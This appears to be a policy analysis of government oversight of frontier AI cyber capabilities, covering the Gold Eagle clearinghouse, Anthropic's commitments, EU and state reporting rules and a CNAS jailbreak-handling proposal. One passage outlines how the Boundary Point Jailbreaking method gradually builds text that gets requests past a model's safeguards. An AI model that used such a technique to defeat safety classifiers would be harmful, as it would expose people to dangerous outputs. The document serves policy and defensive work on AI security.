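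Under section 3, the government first develops a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting CISA's director and other officials. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

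The framework is weaker than a review that a model has to pass. Participation is voluntary, and the section gives the government no power to delay a release. Thirty days of access is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the framework. But the access period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. The government could therefore see a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never released to the public, before companies such as Cisco and Apple began using it.

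The order also says that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. This limits only what officials can do under that section, so it does not guarantee that developers can release a model without permission. When the Commerce Department required approval for foreign users of Fable 5, it relied on its export powers, which the order did not change.

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, CNN, 14 July 2026) reported that they had not yet made one public. By then, the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its latest model. The administration was already influencing releases through an export order and this informal request, without the agreed procedure that its own order called for. Gold found that many in the AI industry wanted more consistent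 rules.

### Anthropic's four commitments

When the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, Anthropic published four commitments to it:

- Early access. For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, chosen government partners will get expanded access to the model and its safeguards before broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside the government's testers.
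- Information about jailbreaks and misuse. Anthropic will quickly investigate significant cases, notify the appropriate officials, and share its new safeguards so that they can test them. Officials will also see its reports on threats before publication.
- Resources. Anthropic will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- A common standard. Anthropic will work with the government and its competitors on voluntary security and evaluation standards for all frontier developers.

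The first commitment builds on almost two years of testing with US agencies. Its most useful part is access to the safeguards, because officials who have already attacked a classifier can better judge a later report that someone has bypassed it.

In the second commitment, Anthropic promises to notify officials of "significant" jailbreaks, but does not define the word or set a deadline. It considered the Amazon technique minor, so it might not have reported it under this commitment. If officials then heard about such a jailbreak from someone else, they could easily suspect that Anthropic had hidden it. Anthropic could avoid this by tying the promise to its severity scale, for example by reporting anything rated medium or higher within 24 hours and sending a monthly list of the rest. The list would take little work and would help officials notice minor findings that become dangerous in combination.

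These are promises by one company, Anthropic, which says strong regulation should make such rules binding on all frontier developers. Until then, a developer that openly reports its jailbreaks may look less safe to officials than one that does not disclose its own.

### How Gold Eagle works

Under section 2(d) of the order, the Treasury must set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. Companies take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse has three tasks: to coordinate searches for software vulnerabilities so that participants don't all scan the same code, to find and confirm vulnerabilities, and to help decide which patches are most urgent and get them to users.

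The White House launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline. It said the clearinghouse had already begun receiving flaws and ranking them by priority (White House, 2026). The White House didn't name the participating companies.

A bank that uses an AI model to find a flaw in a code library can report it through VINCE, an online system that researchers and software makers have used since 2020 to coordinate disclosure. According to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), VINCE was to use automation and AI to sort reports and pass them in order of priority to CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC could then arrange disclosure with the library's maintainers. If other participants had reported the same flaw, Gold Eagle would merge the reports. Once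 a patch existed, Gold Eagle could alert other banks, power companies and government agencies that used the library.

Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a flaw, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) points out. The government has more power over its own systems, because CISA can issue binding directives that tell civilian federal agencies how to prioritise patches. A private hospital that receives the same warning may ignore it.

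Senator Mark Warner, who had seen an earlier draft of the order, called the final version "watered-down". He told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent at a hearing that a purely voluntary arrangement would endanger banks and national security. Bessent replied that the only change was to cut the deadline for setting up the clearinghouse from 90 days to 30 (FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout*, 2026). Warner is right that voluntary reporting will miss some serious flaws, but compulsory reporting would bring in many more reports, and the people who have to check them are already short of time.

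### Whether it accepts jailbreaks

Before the launch, Axios said the clearinghouse would probably also sort reports of jailbreaks and prompt injections. The order gives little support for this, since Section 2(d) refers only to software vulnerabilities and their patches. CISA's August fact sheet, which Cybersecurity Dive quotes, describes Gold Eagle as a way to process "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting", meaning reports of flaws that AI helped to find.

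CISA's legal powers might cover reports of prompts that bypass an AI model's safeguards. Federal law defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. If a safety classifier counts as a security control, a prompt that gets past it could fit this definition. However, the provision that lets CISA receive reports concerns vulnerabilities "relating to critical infrastructure", and it is doubtful whether a chatbot's safeguards qualify.

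Anthropic appears to read the order narrowly. It lists notifying officials of jailbreaks and taking part in the Gold Eagle clearinghouse as separate commitments, which suggests that it does not expect jailbreak reports to simply go to the clearinghouse.

One practical reason to keep jailbreaks out of Gold Eagle is that it exists to get patches to everyone who runs a faulty program, whereas only the developer can block a jailbreak of its hosted model. But some reports contain both software flaws and jailbreaks. If Amazon's researchers had used their jailbreak of Fable 5 to find new software flaws, the flaws would have belonged in Gold Eagle, and the jailbreak would have needed to go to Anthropic and perhaps CAISI. Someone at Gold Eagle would have had to recognise the jailbreak in the report and pass it on.

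The academic tool FLARE-AI sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, the same centre that was due to receive Gold Eagle's sorted reports. CERT/CC may therefore receive reports of jailbreaks, even though the order does not give the clearinghouse the job of handling them.

### How far the clearinghouse has been built

The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes Gold Eagle as housed in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. At launch, the administration had not said which agency would run daily operations, how it would protect sensitive data, or how Gold Eagle would fit in with CISA's existing programmes.

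In August, CISA said it was helping to run the clearinghouse. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, CISA also said in its guidance that Gold Eagle does not replace ordinary disclosure programmes and that companies should keep reporting active attacks through other channels.

The largest documented change came on 17 September, when a new system called VINCE-NT replaced VINCE. CERT/CC had hosted VINCE with CISA's sponsorship, but CISA hosts and manages VINCE-NT itself. French (2026), in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, reports that the new system has clearer forms and automates part of the work of publishing advisories. CISA aims to publish at the same time as the vendor and the finder, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*.

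The move gives the government direct control of the system, which should make it easier to connect with other federal programmes, but it may put off some researchers. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed the Amazon report for Anthropic, told Cybersecurity Dive that researchers and vendors had built up decades of trust in CERT/CC. They also had working relationships with CISA, but a foreign researcher may still be less willing to upload details of an unpatched flaw to a US government server than to a university's.

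In early October, Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and civil society groups. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) found no visible role for CISA in it. A company with an urgent finding may therefore have to deal with the Treasury's clearinghouse, CISA's reporting system and the new task force, and also with CAISI if the finding concerns a model's safeguards.

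### What the clearinghouse can add

Experts disagree about which of Gold Eagle's tasks are worth doing. Alex Stamos, who organised the open letter against the Fable 5 order, sees no need for the government to step in. He would restore the staff and partnerships that CISA has lost, since Congress had already given it the job. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, thinks the problem of false AI reports is probably "a bit outdated", because companies have become much better at telling real flaws from nonsense. The high confirmation rate for Anthropic's findings partly supports his view.

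If he is right, help with patching is more valuable than help with checking. The government knows more than a volunteer maintainer does about which systems foreign spies are targeting. It can also tell a water company how to protect a machine that can't be patched. Lorenc, who has reservations about other parts of the plan, considers this an important role for government.

Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, by Moussouris, points out that a central office can't set one patching order that suits a hospital, a bank and a federal agency, because each uses the software differently. Gold Eagle also can't stop non-participants from scanning the same code. Moussouris expects a smaller benefit, with participants wasting less computing time on the same targets.

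Staffing is the more immediate problem. Moussouris said in August that CERT/CC did not have enough analysts for a programme of this size and that reports might wait for weeks or months. In November, Anthropic alone had roughly 4,100 confirmed flaws that it had not yet reported to maintainers. A team that processed 20 each working day would need almost ten months to get through them. CISA now manages the intake system, but that does not in itself add people to read the reports.

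Private-sector coordination projects may take on some of the work. They include Akrites, the Linux Foundation's response team for open-source projects; Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat; and Athena, from Chainguard. Lorenc, whose firm runs Athena, imagines a flowchart showing people who find flaws whom to contact first. Without one, four coordinators could report the same flaw to the same maintainer, the kind of duplication Gold Eagle is supposed to prevent.

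The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) opposes state-run clearinghouses, arguing that they invite capture by the companies they deal with and give the state a view into proprietary algorithms and model weights. It prefers decentralised disclosure under shared norms, and offers Project Glasswing as a model. The concern about model weights seems overstated for Gold Eagle, which asks for software flaws. Glasswing is also an awkward example of decentralisation, since one company chose the members. Even so, developers and maintainers can coordinate most repairs without the government.

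### Sharing a flaw without being punished for it

Banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, and the Treasury had promised them that the results of their scans would stay private and would not go to regulators. American Banker's *The catch in Trump’s new bank cybersecurity hub* notes that this promise is hard to reconcile with a clearinghouse that is supposed to share findings across the government. A bank that reports 50 flaws in its payment system may help other banks that use the same software, but its regulator may also use the report to question it at the next inspection. Avi Gesser, a lawyer who advises financial firms, thinks the biggest risk is uncertainty about who will get the data and how they may use it.

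The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to ease such fears. According to Wiley Rein, it protects companies from liability when they follow its rules for sharing information about cyber threats and defensive measures, and it offers some antitrust and regulatory protection. The act was due to expire at the end of September. Early that month, the firm advised companies to look for other safeguards, such as a contract with Gold Eagle, in case Congress did not renew it. The firm was also unsure whether the act covered everything Gold Eagle does.

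It is less clear whether the act would protect a developer that reports a jailbreak, because Congress wrote it years before people worried about chatbots explaining how to attack a power grid.

Liability can discourage a company from recording flaws, because a written report can later serve as evidence that the company knew about them. A cautious lawyer might advise staff to discuss findings by phone or to order fewer outside tests. Complete immunity would remove that incentive but would also protect companies that do nothing. A better rule would protect a company from lawsuits if it records a finding, reports it promptly and makes a reasonable effort to fix the flaw, but not if it ignores the finding.

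### Reports that the law requires

The executive order does not require developers to report anything. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include the most capable ones, to test them adversarially and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

A code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, fills in the details. Signatories must normally have qualified independent evaluators test such a model. There are exceptions, for example if the developer has looked for suitable evaluators and found none. The code also sets deadlines for a first report of a serious incident, counted from the day the developer learns of its model's involvement:

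| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A jailbreak that a tester finds and nobody misuses would normally trigger none of these reporting requirements. Amazon's report on Fable 5, for example, involved no victim. The break-ins during Irregular's tests come closer to triggering them, because the models entered real companies' systems. European officials may therefore learn quickly about an attack, but they depend on tests and voluntary reports to learn about the jailbreak that makes one possible.

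The EU AI Act is clearer than US law about what can happen after a finding reaches regulators. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, and ask the developer to reduce the risk. If necessary, it can make the developer restrict or withdraw the model. These powers go as far as the US order against Fable 5 did, but legislators wrote them for AI models, and developers can read in advance how an investigation would proceed.

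New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state after they determine that one has occurred. The developer has some control over when the 72 hours start, because it makes that determination itself.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An audit can reveal that a company has no working process for handling jailbreak reports, even in a year when nothing goes wrong. But an annual audit is too slow for an urgent jailbreak, which may be discovered the week after the auditors leave. A law that required only audits or only incident reporting would therefore miss a good deal.

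### A procedure for jailbreaks

CNAS published its proposal, written by Ben Hayum, on 26 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline. It would make CAISI and the NSA jointly responsible for a standing process. They would receive new jailbreak reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test the attack on other companies' models. They would then rate the danger, inform the rest of the government and decide when the finding could safely be published.

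The two agencies would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Hayum's example of a sudden change is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method that UK AISI developed in February 2026. A well-protected model may refuse every harmful request in an attacker's set, and the refusals don't show whether any attempt came close. With this method, the attacker adds random distortions to the requests until some get through. The attacker also adds a piece of text and keeps revising it to raise the share of requests that succeed, then gradually removes the distortions while keeping that share high. By the end, the requests are readable again and the added text gets them past the safeguards. The same text often works on requests that were not in the original set.

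A method like this can make last year's clean test results much less reassuring within weeks. Officials who heard about it at a monthly meeting would be less likely to treat the next jailbreak as proof that one company was careless.

To rate a jailbreak, CNAS proposes four questions:

- Universality: does it work for one request, many requests in one field, or many fields?
- Depth: does it work for a single answer, a longer conversation, or an agent carrying out a long task?
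- Unlocks: how dangerous is the material it produces, and could people already get it elsewhere?
- Diffusion: how many people could obtain or reproduce it?

The CNAS scheme overlaps with Anthropic's severity scale but differs in two useful ways. It isn't limited to cyberattacks, and it includes a question about depth, which matters because a jailbreak that fails after one answer is of little use for an attack that takes a hundred steps. The scheme has no points or thresholds, so two officials could give the same answers to all four questions and still disagree about whether the danger was high.

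The government's response would depend on the risk rating. For a small risk, the developer might only have to block the technique. For a larger one, the developer could redesign the safeguards or limit access to users whose identity it has checked. The strongest measure would be to end public access to the model. The government could also strengthen the systems that an attacker would probably target.

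Amazon's jailbreak would probably have rated low on the first three questions, if Anthropic's retest is right, and high on diffusion because its wording was so simple. A targeted fix would have been the natural response, and CAISI might have concluded this within a day or two with the written report.

CNAS doesn't say how long the agencies would have to reach a rating under the proposal, whether the developer could contest it, or which legal power officials would use if the developer refused to act. Giving the agencies a say over publication could also let them silence a researcher who had found an embarrassing weakness. A fixed limit on how long they could delay publication would reduce this risk.

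### Early notice and its dangers

Governments have good reason to want findings early, because an agency that hears about a flaw before the public does can patch or disconnect its own machines. A jailbreak may be worth knowing about even if officials can't fix it themselves, since they can warn banks to expect more skilled attacks or ask the developer to watch for the technique.

Officials can also overreact. Security leaders told Axios in June that developers who feared punishment might remove abilities that defenders rely on, such as writing a proof of concept for a flaw. American defenders could then have weaker models than attackers, who could use foreign or downloadable ones. A shared scale would help, though it can't stop officials from acting for political reasons.

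Storing many unpatched flaws in one place creates another danger. Moussouris calls such a store a "bug jackpot" for hackers, who could break into one system instead of a thousand. The government's record gives some grounds for concern. CISA, which now hosts the system that receives the reports, left keys to its cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months, according to Luta Security. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reports that an intruder got into part of the Treasury's financial crime bureau's systems in late November. The article mentions no connection with Gold Eagle, so the incident is evidence about the Treasury's security in general, not about the clearinghouse.

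Finally, the government may want to keep a flaw for its own use. The NSA defends American systems but also breaks into foreign ones, and unpatched flaws help it break in. In 2017, attackers spread the WannaCry ransomware with EternalBlue, an exploit that the NSA had developed and failed to keep secret. Section 2(d) directs the clearinghouse to get flaws fixed, but it doesn't prohibit the NSA, which the Treasury must consult, from using what it learns there. The administration could settle this with a written rule that any flaw reported to Gold Eagle goes promptly to whoever can fix it. Companies would have more reason to report flaws if they knew that the government could not withhold them.
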